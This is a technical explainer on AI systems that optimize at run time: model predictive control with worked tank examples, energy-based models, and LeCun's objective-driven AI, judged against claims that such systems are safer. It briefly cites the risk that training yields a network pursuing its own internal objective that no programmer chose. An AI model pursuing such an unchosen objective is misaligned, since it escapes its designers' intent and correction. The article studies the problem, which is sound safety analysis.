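# AI systems that optimize an explicit objective at run time: model predictive control, energy-based models and objective-driven AI

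## What it means to optimize at run time

A system that optimizes at run time searches for an output each time someone uses it. It generates candidates, scores them against an explicit objective and returns the best one it finds. A navigation app, for example, compares routes across its map and returns the one with the shortest estimated travel time, rather than storing an answer for every pair of addresses. Most neural networks do no such search. Training sets their weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside them, and the trained network then turns each input into an output through a fixed series of calculations.

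Three designs rely on search. Model predictive control, used in oil refineries and chemical plants since the 1980s, computes the series of control moves with the lowest predicted cost over the near future, carries out the first move, then measures the plant again and repeats the computation. An energy-based model gives each possible answer a score, called its *energy*, for how badly it fits an input, and searches for an answer with a low score. A trained network usually computes the energy. Objective-driven AI is Yann LeCun's proposal for general-purpose systems that use a learned model of the world to choose actions that minimize a task cost and a set of fixed safety costs. In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) calls its planning step identical to model predictive control.

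Supporters claim that these systems are safer than trained networks whose aims nobody wrote down. Testing that claim requires knowing what parts the systems have and which part is supposed to make them safe.

### Objectives, world models and policies

An *objective*, or *cost*, is a function that gives each possible output or plan a number, where lower is better. Some fields maximize a score instead, which is equivalent to minimizing its negative. In the navigation app, the objective is the travel time in minutes. An optimization problem also needs a feasible region, the set of options to search, as Flint explains in *The ground of optimization*. For the app, that is the set of routes along roads open to cars.

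A *world model* is the part of a system that predicts what will follow from an action. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) reduces it to a model that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and returns the next state. The app's world model is its map with a speed for every road, which it uses to predict where the car will be after each turn. The *planner* is the procedure that uses those predictions to search for the series of actions with the lowest cost, and the *horizon* is how many steps ahead it searches.

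A *policy* maps what a system observes directly to an action, with no explicit search. A commuter who turns left at the church every morning out of habit follows one. *Reinforcement learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook on learning from reward, uses the word more broadly and lets a policy include a search, but the narrow sense is more useful here for distinguishing policies from systems that search at run time. If the road past the church closes, the commuter's habit still leads to a left turn, while the navigation app finds a different route without retraining as soon as its map shows the closure. If the map doesn't show the closure, the app also directs the driver to the closed road.

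The commuter's habit is only to turn left at the church, but anyone who watched for a month would conclude that the goal was to reach the office. An *implicit goal* is an aim that a system's behaviour suggests but that is written nowhere in the system. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the alignment researchers Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the term "behavioral objective" for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize. They warn that the term can be applied to anything, since even a brick can be said to have the objective of behaving like a brick.

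Flint's essay describes a program that finds the square root of two by a run-time search simple enough to follow by hand. The program minimizes the objective (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. It starts from a guess of x = 1, where the objective is 1. The slope there, 4x(x² − 2), is −4, and the negative sign means that a larger x will lower the objective. The program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x, which gives 1.004 and lowers the objective to about 0.984. It repeats this step until the slope is almost zero, near x = 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate with 1.9 halfway through, the following steps bring it back to the same answer, whereas most computer programs would crash or return something wrong if their data were changed this way.

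### Optimized systems and optimizing systems

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They illustrate the difference with a bottle cap, an example from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. A cap keeps water in the bottle very well because its designer mentally compared possible caps, but the cap itself runs no search.

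Like the cap, an image classifier has been optimized but generally does not optimize anything when it is used. Training searched an enormous space of weights for those that gave few errors, and the trained classifier generally just computes a label.

Thermostats are slightly awkward to classify because, as Demski points out in *Selection vs Control*, real ones explicitly represent their target temperature, so a person can read the target off the dial and change it. But a thermostat is still a policy, because it switches the heating on below the target and off above it without searching over possible heating schedules.

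A chess engine searches by considering many moves, predicting the positions they lead to and scoring each one. A refinery controller running model predictive control does the same with valve settings and temperatures. Both systems were also optimized themselves. Programmers or a training process tuned the engine's scoring of positions, and engineers adjusted the controller's model until it matched measurements from the plant. A system can therefore be a product of optimization and also optimize while it runs. The essay *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* goes further and claims that every system guided by predictions grew out of some earlier process of selection, and often keeps traces of it.

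Why would a designer pay for search twice, once in training and again at every use? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose that a system must handle N different situations, each of which needs its own behaviour. Training has a total budget P of optimization, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Building a system that can itself contribute x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of that budget, and training has to spread the rest over all N situations. Each situation then receives

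(P − f(x)) / N + x.

In a simple example, training has a budget of 1,000 bits, and building a searcher that adds 20 bits in every situation uses 500 of them. With 10 situations, training alone gives each one 100 bits, while the version with search gives only 50 + 20 = 70. With 1,000 situations, training alone gives each one 1 bit, while the version with search gives 0.5 + 20 = 20.5. The model's inventors acknowledge that its simplifications are questionable, but it captures why search helps in chess, where nearly every game soon reaches a position that no one has seen before. They also use the model to argue that training in a varied enough environment could favour a network that runs its own search, towards an objective that no programmer chose.

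Designers can also move computation the other way, out of run time. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning as a way of doing the search during training instead of for every input. For some plants, control engineers can solve the controller's optimization problem in advance for every state the plant might be in, and store the solutions as a table of simple formulas. The controller then looks up its move in the table. It makes the same moves as a controller that searches, but it no longer optimizes by the definition above.

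Some people find that result unsatisfactory and prefer to define optimization by behaviour. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of end states, even when it is disturbed along the way. A growing tree and a ball rolling into a valley both meet this definition. The research wiki page *Defining optimization* notes that there is no agreed formal definition. The definition by internal search fits the present question better, because the claim at issue concerns an objective that people can find inside the machine, and a ball rolling into a valley has no such objective.

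### Written parts and learned parts

A planner needs a world model and an objective. People can write each one by hand or have a machine learn it from data, which gives four combinations.

| World model | Objective | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Written | An older chess program: the rules of the game predict each position, and a programmer's formula scores it by counting pieces |
| Written | Learned | AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go: the rules are given, and a trained network scores positions |
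| Learned | Written | A typical refinery controller: engineers fit the model to plant data and write the cost themselves |
| Learned | Learned | An agent that plans with one network trained to predict the next state and another trained to predict reward |

AlphaZero's place in the table depends on the values its search compares. A programmer defined what counts as winning, but the search seldom reaches the end of a game, so it mostly compares the network's estimates of who will win, which the network learned in training.

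Many real objectives also combine terms from different origins, which a designer can add together. Dai and Du give the example of a robot whose planner minimizes the sum of a term learned from data, which scores whether a movement looks plausible, and further terms that express the destination and the obstacles to avoid. Such an objective can include both a line of arithmetic that anyone can check and a network with millions of weights.

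In all four combinations, the objective is *explicit* in the sense that it is a separate component that takes a plan and returns a number. But people can read the rule that produces the number only if people wrote it.

### The safety claim in four parts

The claim is usually stated briefly. LeCun (2024) says future AI should be controllable and safe by design, "not by fine-tuning". In a reply to Yoshua Bengio, reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he wants systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails. The claim is disputed. Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts at most that the architecture might lead to controllable AI if someone first solves a hard open problem. Much of the disagreement is easier to follow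 if we split the claim into four properties: the objective is readable, complete, enforced and changeable. A system can have some of these without the others. The thermostat's target is readable and changeable although the device never searches, and a learned energy function can be easy to replace but very hard to read.

The objective is *readable* if people can see what the system is optimizing for. For example, a refinery engineer can open the controller's settings and see the target temperatures and flows, each with a weight for how much a deviation counts. A practical test of readability is whether someone who has studied the objective can tell which of two outcomes it would rank lower, even if the system has never encountered either.

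An objective is *complete* if nothing else in the system steers the result. In the square-root program, the starting guess also steers it. The program settles on −1.41421 if it starts from −1 instead of 1, because the cost is zero at both roots. In larger systems, other components can have the same effect. LeCun and Manyika explain that programs for chess and Go use a network to score every possible move and then explore only those that look best, so the search never evaluates the objective on the moves the network discards. For the objective to be complete, such components must only help the search find low-cost outputs.

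A *guardrail* is a cost term or limit meant to keep a system safe whatever task it is given, and the objective is *enforced* if its guardrails hold in operation. Suppose the navigation app should keep cars away from schools. Its designer could add a ten-minute penalty for every street beside a school. This is a *soft constraint*, and the app will still choose such a street if it saves more than ten minutes. The designer could instead delete those streets from the map. This is a *hard constraint*, and the app will never accept a route that includes one. But if the map puts a school in the wrong place, the app will keep to its constraint and still send traffic past the children. Demski distinguishes a search, which is judged by how good its choices are inside its own model, from a controller, which is judged by what happens in the world. As a safety property, enforcement has to be judged by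 what happens in the world.

Finally, the objective is *changeable* if editing it changes behaviour as intended. Flint calls the basic capacity retargetability, meaning that a tiny alteration gives the system a new target while leaving it just as effective. Changing a few memory registers will make a robot carry a vase to a different table, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different valley. The square-root program is retargetable, since replacing the 2 in its formula with a 3 makes it return the square root of three. A trained policy has no such place to edit, so the usual way to change its target is more training. Even when the objective is easy to edit, the result may not be what was intended. A driver who switches the app from shortest time to shortest distance will get a different route, but it may follow a farm track the driver didn't want to take.

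## How model predictive control works and what it guarantees

A model predictive controller plans a series of moves, carries out only the first, and then plans again from new measurements. Before it plans each time, it has to estimate the current state of the system it controls.

The *state* is the set of numbers the model needs to predict what happens next, such as levels, temperatures and flows. Sensors rarely measure all of these, or measure them exactly, so an estimator combines the latest readings with the model's own prediction. If the model predicted a level of 1 and a noisy gauge reads 1.4, an estimator that weights both equally will use 1.2. Much of the theory skips this step. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) develop the main results of their standard textbook, *Model Predictive Control*, for a controller that has the exact state, though they note that this is rare in practice.

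The controller discards most of each plan because the later moves rest on predictions that the next measurement may contradict. Solving the problem again at each step lets it respond to what the plant actually did.

### The optimization problem

At each step the controller solves the following problem, where x is the state, u is the move and n is the horizon:

minimize ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + V(xₙ)

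subject to

- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), starting from the current state x₀
- xₖ in X and uₖ in U
- xₙ in T

The *stage cost* ℓ assigns a number to each step of the plan, usually the distance from a target plus the effort of the move. The function f is the world model, which control engineers call the *dynamics*. X and U are the sets of states and moves that the hard constraints permit, for example temperatures below 400 degrees and valve openings between 0 and 100 percent.

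The last two ingredients, the *terminal cost* V and the *terminal set* T, apply only to the state at the end of the plan. Ideally the controller would minimize the cost over the whole future, but that problem is usually too hard to solve in the time available, so the plan covers only a finite horizon. The terminal cost accounts for the cost after the horizon, and the terminal set contains the states in which the plan may end, chosen so that the plant can continue safely from them.

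### A tank with a pump

Suppose that a pump changes the level x of a water tank by u at each step, adding water if u is positive and removing it if u is negative. The tank starts at 0, the target is 5 and the horizon is two steps. The objective is

(x₁ − 5)² + (x₂ − 5)² + u₀² + u₁².

The first two terms penalize distance from the target, and the last two penalize pumping. The starting level is also off target, but the objective leaves out that error because no plan can change it.

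Since x₁ = u₀ and x₂ = u₀ + u₁, the cost depends only on the two moves. At the minimum, its derivative with respect to each move is zero, which gives 3u₀ + u₁ = 10 and u₀ + 2u₁ = 5. The solution is u₀ = 3 and u₁ = 1. This plan takes the level to 3 and then 4, at a cost of 15. Filling the tank in one move would cost 25, and doing nothing would cost 50.

Now suppose the pump can move the level by at most 1 per step in either direction. The best plan becomes 1 and 1, with predicted levels of 1 and 2. The controller makes the first move, but a storm fills the tank at the same time and the gauge reads 6. The second move of the old plan would have added more water. A new search from 6 gives −0.6 and −0.2 instead, so the pump starts to drain the tank.

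If nothing else goes wrong, the level is then 5.4, and the next search gives a move of −0.24 rather than the planned −0.2, because the two-step window has moved forward and now includes a step that the previous search did not cover. So even with a perfect model, the controller's actual path need not match any plan it has computed, and a plan shown on the screen is a forecast that the controller will revise.

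For any level x, the first move is 0.6(5 − x), cut off at 1 or −1 if it exceeds the pump's limits. Rawlings and colleagues derive the same rule for a version of this example with the target at 0. Without the limits, the factor of 0.6 would become 0.5 with a one-step horizon, about 0.615 with a three-step horizon, and about 0.618 with an infinite one. Looking two steps ahead is therefore almost as good as looking ahead forever in this tank, though many plants need a much longer horizon.

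### Why a safe plan now implies a safe plan later

A planner with too short a horizon can drive a car so close to a wall that it cannot brake in time, for example to within ten metres at 100 km/h. Each plan the planner accepted kept the car off the wall, but only for the few steps the plan covered. At the next step, the planner finds no acceptable plan.

Control engineers therefore want *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the controller can find a plan within the limits now, it will also find one at every later step. The terminal set provides this, but its designer must show that from every state in the set, some permitted move keeps the plant inside it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that removing the move just made from the current plan and adding one of these permitted moves at the end gives a valid plan for the next step.

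For the tank, let the terminal set be all levels from 4 to 6, and let the safe move from a level x in that set be 5 − x, which reaches the target in one step and stays within the pump's limits. From a level of 2, the only two-step plan that ends in the set is to add 1 twice, which takes the level to 3 and then 4. After the first move, the rest of the plan takes the level from 3 to 4, and the appended safe move takes it from 4 to 5.

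This guarantee restricts where the controller can start. From the original level of 0, a two-step plan reaches at most 2, so it cannot end in the terminal set and the optimization problem has no solution. The designer would need a horizon of at least four steps, and longer horizons require more computation.

### The proof from a falling cost

Recursive feasibility keeps the plant within its limits but doesn't bring it to the target. Engineers therefore also prove *asymptotic stability*, which means that a plant that starts near the target stays near it, and one that starts anywhere in the permitted starting region converges to it. *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) is the standard reference, and Rawlings and colleagues give the full proof.

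The idea is to show that the cost of the best plan falls at every step. In the tank, take the stage cost (x − 5)² + u² and the terminal cost 2(x − 5)². From level 2, the plan costs 10 for the first step, 5 for the second and 2 for ending at level 4, a total of 17. After the first move, the shifted plan costs 5 for the step from 3, 2 for the step from 4 and nothing for ending at the target. Its total is 7, which is the old total minus the first step's cost of 10. The controller then searches again and finds a slightly better plan, which costs about 6.67.

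In general, if J(x) is the cost of the best plan from state x and x⁺ is the next state, then

J(x⁺) ≤ J(x) − ℓ(x, u₀).

The stage cost is positive everywhere except at the target, so J keeps falling until the plant gets there. Rawlings and colleagues compare J to the energy of a mechanical system, which friction reduces until the system comes to rest.

The theorem needs all of the following assumptions:

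- The dynamics and the costs are continuous, and the plant can rest at the target at zero cost.
- The permitted states and moves form a set that includes its own boundary, and the moves have finite limits. The terminal set also includes its boundary, has a finite size and contains the target.
- From every state in the terminal set, some permitted move keeps the plant in the set and lowers the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that move.
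- The stage cost is at least as large as some function that is zero at the target and grows without limit as the distance increases. The terminal cost stays below another function of this kind.
- The cost of the best plan also stays below such a function, so that it is small near the target. This follows automatically if the terminal set surrounds the target.
- A plan that meets every constraint exists at the first step.
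- The controller has the exact state, the plant does exactly what the model predicts and the search finds the true minimum.

The solver does not have to find the true minimum. The inequality holds for any plan whose objective value is no higher than the shifted plan's, so a solver can start from the shifted plan and improve it for as long as time allows. Rawlings and colleagues also cover controllers of this type, for which the proof still requires the plant to follow the prediction.

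Some stable controllers don't meet these conditions. The first version of the tank, with its terminal cost of (x − 5)² and no terminal set, fails the third condition but still settles at 5. Designing the terminal ingredients can be difficult for a complicated plant, and researchers are still looking for ways to avoid it. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) points out that without the terminal constraint, recursive feasibility depends on a condition that is very hard to ensure, namely that from every permitted state, some permitted move leads to another permitted state. The car lacked this property. The paper proposes a controller that keeps the guarantees without an explicitly designed terminal cost and set.

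The theorem supports the part of the safety claim about whether constraints hold in operation. Under its assumptions, the plant will never break a limit and will reach its target, which is more than anyone can usually prove about a trained policy. But the proof works for any target at which the plant can rest within its limits, including one entered by mistake. If an engineer sets a tank's target level to 50 instead of 5 and the constraints don't include the height of the rim, the theorem guarantees that the tank will overflow.

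### When the model is wrong

No real plant meets the last assumption, so it matters how quickly the guarantees fail when the model is inaccurate. If the tank in the simple example without a terminal set has a leak of 0.3 per step that the model leaves out, the level settles at 4.5 instead of 5. At every step from then on, the controller adds 0.3, predicts 4.8 and measures 4.5 again. The usual remedy is to add the leak to the model as an unknown quantity and have the estimator calculate its size from the repeated prediction errors.

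A pump stronger than the model assumes can cause worse problems. If each move has twice the expected effect, a level of 4 leads to a move of 0.6 that raises it by 1.2, to 5.2. The controller overshoots by less each time, and the level still settles at 5. The level settles with any pump up to 3.3 times as strong as the model assumes. At four times, every correction is larger than the error it was meant to fix, and the level keeps swinging between about 3 and 7.

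So feedback absorbs a fair amount of model error in a simple plant like this one, but not in every system. Rawlings and colleagues describe a nonlinear system with only two state variables in which the controller's action jumps abruptly as the state changes slightly. Near such a jump, a tiny measurement error can produce a completely different action.

Model errors can also destroy recursive feasibility. Suppose the tank with the terminal set starts at 2. The controller adds 1 and expects a level of 3, but a burst pipe leaves it at 1.8. Two more moves can raise it to at most 3.8, which is outside the terminal set, so the search finds no acceptable plan. The designer has to decide in advance what the controller should do then. For example, it could relax a limit, with a penalty for exceeding it, or hand over to a backup controller.

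*Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies the method to the spread of a disease through a network. Its basic guarantee requires the model to represent the epidemic exactly and the forecast of transmission rates to be correct at every step of the horizon. In practice, the controller recalibrates the model and the forecast as it runs. According to the paper, this can invalidate the guarantee for future steps, but the step already taken stays safe. A robust version replaces the ordinary constraints with worst-case ones, which restores recursive feasibility as long as the forecast error stays within a known bound.

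### Planning with a margin for error

*Robust* model predictive control starts from a bound on how wrong the predictions can be. The most direct approach is to search for the plan with the best worst case, but the computation required grows quickly with the length of the horizon. Even if a disturbance can take only two values at each step, a horizon of 20 steps has over a million possible disturbance sequences.

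*Tube* model predictive control handles disturbances with less computation. The controller plans as if there were no disturbances, and a simple correction rule keeps the plant's actual path inside a tube around the planned path. The planner keeps the whole tube within the limits.

Suppose rain and leaks can change the tank's level by up to 0.2 per step, in either direction. At each step, the pump makes the planned move plus a correction that cancels the current gap between the real and the planned level. New disturbances can then open a gap of at most 0.2, so the real level always stays within 0.2 of the plan. If the rim is at 6, the planner must treat 5.8 as the limit. It must also leave 0.2 of the pump's capacity free for corrections, so it can plan moves of at most 0.8.

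These margins slow the controller down, so getting from 0 to 4 takes five planned steps instead of four. The real level will also keep varying within 0.2 of the target instead of settling on it. Larger disturbances make both effects much worse. If disturbances could change the level by 1 per step, correcting for them would take the pump's entire capacity and leave none for the planner to use. For a nonlinear plant, even computing the width of the tube can be hard.

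Robust control therefore assumes that the model's errors stay within a bound, rather than that the model is exact. This is an improvement because engineers can often measure how far past predictions missed. But someone has to choose the bound, and the guarantee no longer holds if a disturbance exceeds it.

### Storing the answers instead of searching

The tank's controller doesn't need to search at all. For a given set of limits that the plan runs into, the conditions for a minimum are just linear equations. If u₀ is stuck at 1, for example, the best second move is (4 − x)/2. Working through the possible cases gives the whole solution in advance:

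| Current level x | Planned moves |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | 1, then 1 |
| 2 to 3⅓ | 1, then (4 − x)/2 |
| 3⅓ to 6⅔ | 0.6(5 − x), then 0.2(5 − x) |
| 6⅔ to 8 | −1, then (6 − x)/2 |
| Above 8 | −1, then −1 |

The controller carries out only the first move, so it could store three rules: add 1 when x is below 3⅓, remove 1 when x is above 6⅔, and use 0.6(5 − x) in between.

Engineers call this *explicit* model predictive control. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000) gave an algorithm that finds such rules for linear plants with limits on their inputs. The stored controller has all the stability and performance properties of the one that optimizes at run time, but it only has to evaluate a simple linear function. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad, Morari and colleagues, 2002) covered finite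 and infinite horizons, with limits on states as well as inputs, and showed that the solution always consists of linear pieces that join without jumps.

Stored rules suit small, fast systems. Lecture slides from the Automatic Control Laboratory give the example of a multi-core processor, whose controller has to track workload requests, save power and keep the temperature within limits. For larger problems, the table of rules becomes too large. Each move in the tank example can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, so a two-step plan has nine possible combinations, of which five actually occur. A 20-step plan has about 3.5 billion possible combinations. Tøndel and Johansen (2002), in *Complexity Reduction in Explicit Linear Model Predictive Control*, identify this growth as the method's main drawback and study ways to reduce it.

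In principle, a table listing the move for each state exists for any model predictive controller, because the controller follows a fixed rule from states to moves. Conventional control computes its rule in advance and model predictive control computes it one state at a time as the plant runs, but Rawlings and colleagues write that "this is not an essential difference".

### What the equivalence means for safety

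LeCun presents planning by search as part of what would make AI controllable, while Hubinger and colleagues warn about trained networks that run their own search. The tank example suggests that neither the safety nor the danger can come from searching itself. Nobody could tell the two controllers apart by watching the water, because they keep to the same limits and converge to the same level, and with a target of 50 both would flood the room. Any guarantees for either controller come from the objective, the constraints, the model and the proof that connects them.

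Search makes the system easier to change. If a technician installs a pump that can move the level by 2 per step, the searching controller needs one new number, but the stored rules have to be recomputed. Until then, the controller that relies on them will use only half of the new pump's capacity.

Search also keeps the objective available for people to read. Stored rules alone don't reveal it, because different objectives can produce the same rules. For example, a controller that looks only one step ahead and minimizes 3(x₁ − 5)² + 2u₀² produces exactly the same three rules as the two-step controller, though its objective weights accuracy and effort differently. Someone who finds the table without its documentation can tell that it steers towards 5, but not which objective it came from. People examining a trained policy are in a similar position, except that they don't have a neat table to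 start from.

In other respects the table is easier to trust. An engineer can check every region before the plant starts, and a lookup takes a short, predictable time, whereas a solver might run out of time or stop at a poor plan. For a small plant whose objective will never change, there is a good case that searching in advance is safer.

Engineers rarely have that choice for large plants. A table covering ten state variables with 100 values each would need 10²⁰ entries, more than anyone could store, let alone check. A searching controller, like a chess engine, can still compute a move for a state that no engineer considered. But engineers can test only a tiny sample of its moves before they switch it on, and must rely on the model and the objective for the rest.

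## How energy-based models produce an answer

A model predictive controller usually minimizes an objective that an engineer wrote, whereas an energy-based model usually learns its objective from examples. This learned objective takes an input x, such as a photograph, and a candidate answer y, such as a label, and returns the energy E(x, y), which is low if y fits x. To answer, the system holds x fixed and looks for the y with the lowest energy.

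*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes this as fixing the observed values and searching for the rest. Which values are fixed can differ from one use to the next. With the energy (y² − x)², for example, fixing x at 9 and searching for y gives a square root of 9, while fixing y at 3 and searching for x gives the square of 3. Dai and Du point out that a model of whole images can fill in a damaged picture in the same way if the visible pixels stay fixed.

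The search method depends on the kind of answer. If there are only ten possible labels, the system can compute all ten energies and choose the label with the lowest. If the answer is a set of continuous numbers and the energy is smooth, the system can use *gradient descent*, adjusting the numbers step by step against the slope, as the square-root program in the first section did.

### Two correct answers

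The energy (y² − x)² turns that program into a small energy-based model, with the number whose root we want as the input. For x = 4, the energy is zero at both 2 and −2, and its slope is 4y(y² − 4). Suppose the search starts from y = 1 and each step subtracts 0.05 times the slope:

| Step | y | Slope | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −12 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.6 | −9.2 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
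| 3 | 1.96 | −1.3 | 0.03 |

The estimate overshoots by less each time and settles at 2. A search that starts at y = −1 produces the same values with the opposite sign and settles at −2.

Now suppose we train an ordinary network to return the answer directly, using data in which the answer to 4 is 2 half the time and −2 the other half. Regression minimizes the average squared error, which is p² + 4 for a prediction p, so the best prediction is 0. This is the average of the two correct answers, and it is wrong even though every training example was correct. Its energy is 16, which is worse than the energy of the search's initial guess.

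Dai and Du show that regression is a special case of an energy-based model. Its energy is proportional to (y − f(x))², where f is the network, so the energy has exactly one lowest point for each input. A more general energy function can have a separate low point for each correct answer.

Energy-based models don't have this advantage over every kind of network. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so it can split the probability between two good words. But for continuous quantities like positions or images, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) explain in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* that ordinary networks need extra techniques, such as dividing the possible values into a finite set of codes.

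The search can also go wrong even when the energy function is good. From y = 3, the slope is 60, so the first step subtracts 3 and lands exactly on 0, the top of the hill between the two valleys. The slope there is zero, so the search stops with an energy of 16. A small random nudge would send it down one side or the other. If each step instead subtracts 0.1 times the slope, a search from y = 1 keeps jumping around and never settles. The step size can therefore affect the result, as the starting guess did in the first section.

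### Hopfield's memories

The idea of computing an answer by moving downhill on an energy function goes back to a type of network that John Hopfield described in 1982. A Hopfield network stores patterns as low points of the function and can recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, credit Hopfield's 1982 paper with helping to end a long decline in neural network research.

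For example, a network might store a single picture of five pixels, each either black or white. Its energy for any five-pixel picture is −m²/2, where m is the number of pixels that match the stored picture minus the number that don't. The energy is −12.5 for the stored picture and −4.5 for a copy with one wrong pixel. The network checks the pixels one at a time, flips a pixel if that lowers the energy, and stops when no flip would lower it. Given the copy, it therefore corrects the wrong pixel and leaves the others unchanged.

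Krotov and colleagues compare the way an energy-based model produces an answer to a ball rolling downhill, where the starting position is the question and the resting place is the answer. The model can take more steps on a hard question than on an easy one, whereas an ordinary ten-layer network always takes ten.

Even this tiny network has an unintended low point, the negative of the stored picture. Reversing every pixel gives m = −5 and therefore the same energy of −12.5. A damaged copy with four wrong pixels ends up at this negative. Storing more pictures makes the problem worse, and Krotov and colleagues show that beyond a certain number, the low points no longer correspond to the stored pictures.

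### Why training must also raise energies

Hopfield's formula sets the energies directly from the stored patterns. In most modern models, training adjusts the weights of a network until it computes suitable energies. Training must do more than lower the energy of every correct pair of input and answer in the data.

Suppose training sets the numbers a and b in the energy (ay² − bx)². For correct pairs, y² equals x, so the energy is (a − b)²x², which is zero whenever a equals b. With a = b = 1, this is the intended energy function. With a = b = 0, every answer to every input has zero energy, so the search stops wherever it starts. Researchers call this failure *collapse*. Training on correct pairs alone doesn't favor either setting, because both give those pairs zero energy.

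An energy function flexible enough to have two minima can also collapse, meaning that it becomes flat and gives every y the same energy. Regression can't collapse, as LeCun (2024) notes in *Objective-Driven AI*, because its energy, (y − f(x))², rises on both sides of f(x) whatever the network computes.

*Contrastive* methods prevent collapse by raising the energy of wrong answers while lowering the energy of correct ones. For the input 4 and the wrong answer 3, the example's energy is (9a − 4b)². If training must raise this to 25 while keeping the energy of correct pairs at zero, a and b must both be 1 or both be −1, and either choice restores (y² − x)².

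Someone still has to choose which wrong answers to use in training. Dai and Du describe methods that run the model's own search and raise the energy of what it finds, so that training corrects falsely low energies as they appear. Random noise takes less computation to produce, but the network learns little from it if it looks nothing like real data. LeCun and colleagues state the basic problem in their tutorial slides: "There are too many bad answers!" Testing ten values of a single number takes ten trials, but testing every combination of ten values for 100 pixels would take 10¹⁰⁰.

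*Regularized* methods instead limit how many answers can have low energy, so they need no examples of wrong answers. In the example, if a designer fixes a at 1, at most two answers to a given input can have zero energy, whatever the value of b. LeCun's simplest case is K-means, which groups data around a fixed number of centres. If the energy is the squared distance to the nearest centre, then with ten centres only ten points can have zero energy. LeCun recommends regularized methods over contrastive ones and relies on them in his plans for learned world models.

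### Training through the search itself

Several newer models are trained on the result of the search. Training starts from a random guess, runs a few steps of gradient descent on the current energy function and measures how far the result is from the correct answer. It then adjusts the weights so that the same steps would end closer to that answer. This requires second derivatives, because each search step already uses a first derivative. A flat energy function would do poorly in this training, because the search would never leave its starting guess.

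But this method trains the energy function so that the search ends at a good answer, which need not be the point of lowest energy. For example, the energy could be (y² − bx)², with b trained so that a single gradient step from y = 1 reaches the answer 2 when x is 4. If the step size is 0.05, the solution is b = 1.5, because the slope at y = 1 is then −20 and subtracting 0.05 times the slope adds 1 to y. But among positive values of y, the energy is lowest at about 2.45, and a second step would take the estimate to 2.8. Dai and Du warn that training with a limited number of steps doesn't by itself guarantee that a longer search will give better predictions.

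Gladstone and colleagues mostly trained with two or three steps, because more steps made training unstable. To shape the energy function beyond those few steps, they randomized the number and size of the steps, added noise, and started some searches where earlier ones had stopped. Without the random step sizes, extra steps at run time made the predictions slightly worse.

Training through the search can also bring back the averaging problem. If training pairs each starting guess at random with either 2 or −2 as the correct answer, the endpoint with the smallest average squared error is again 0. Gladstone and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model to draw pictures from captions. Hundreds of photographs shared a caption like "giraffe with a long neck", and the model often produced a blur. They believe their training method merged the valleys around the photographs into one.

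*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running several searches and training the model on the one that comes closest to any valid answer, with that answer as the target. In the square-root example, the model would learn to reach 2 from starting points on the right and −2 from those on the left. The method raised accuracy from 65 to 100 percent on a chess puzzle with many solutions, in which the model must place eight queens so that none attacks another. An energy function can represent several correct answers, but whether it does depends on its training.

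### How an Energy-Based Transformer predicts the next word

Gladstone and colleagues built their *Energy-Based Transformer* from the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. An ordinary language model calculates the probabilities of the possible next words in a single pass. The Energy-Based Transformer searches for those probabilities instead:

1. It draws a random number for each of about 50,000 words and word fragments, and converts these numbers into probabilities. This is the first guess.
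2. The network takes in the text so far together with the guess, and returns an energy.
3. The system computes how the energy would change if each of the 50,000 numbers changed slightly. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. It moves all the numbers a small distance in the direction that lowers the energy.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, either a set number of times or until some condition tells it to stop early.
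6. It can run the whole search again from other random guesses, compare the final energies and keep the result with the lowest one.

The system then picks a word using these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again for the next word.

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Following a proposed path through a maze shows whether it reaches the exit, but finding that path may take much longer. Gladstone and colleagues therefore train the network to check answers and use its slopes to generate them.

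Restarts can find a better answer that extra steps would not reach, but only if one of them begins in the valley that contains it. Suppose we add y to the square-root energy, giving (y² − 4)² + y, so that negative answers have lower energy than positive ones. A search from 1 settles near 2 with an energy of about 2, and more steps will not take it out of that valley. A second search from −1 settles near −2 with an energy of about −2, and the comparison in step 6 selects it.

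Choosing the lowest energy from more candidates also increases the chance of picking an answer that the network scores too favourably. Gladstone and colleagues found that, in a version trained on little text, choosing among ten candidates was hardly better than choosing between two, and sometimes worse. They suspect that the larger set contained bad predictions with low energy. The problem shrank as they trained on more text.

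Chen and colleagues stop their search once the slope is nearly zero, which greatly reduces the computation needed. But a search can also stop at a low point that isn't the lowest, or at the top of a hill, like the search that landed on 0. They therefore train the model so that searches tend to settle only on correct answers. When they run several searches, they pick the result with the lowest energy, which is correct more often than the result with the slope closest to zero.

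### What people can inspect

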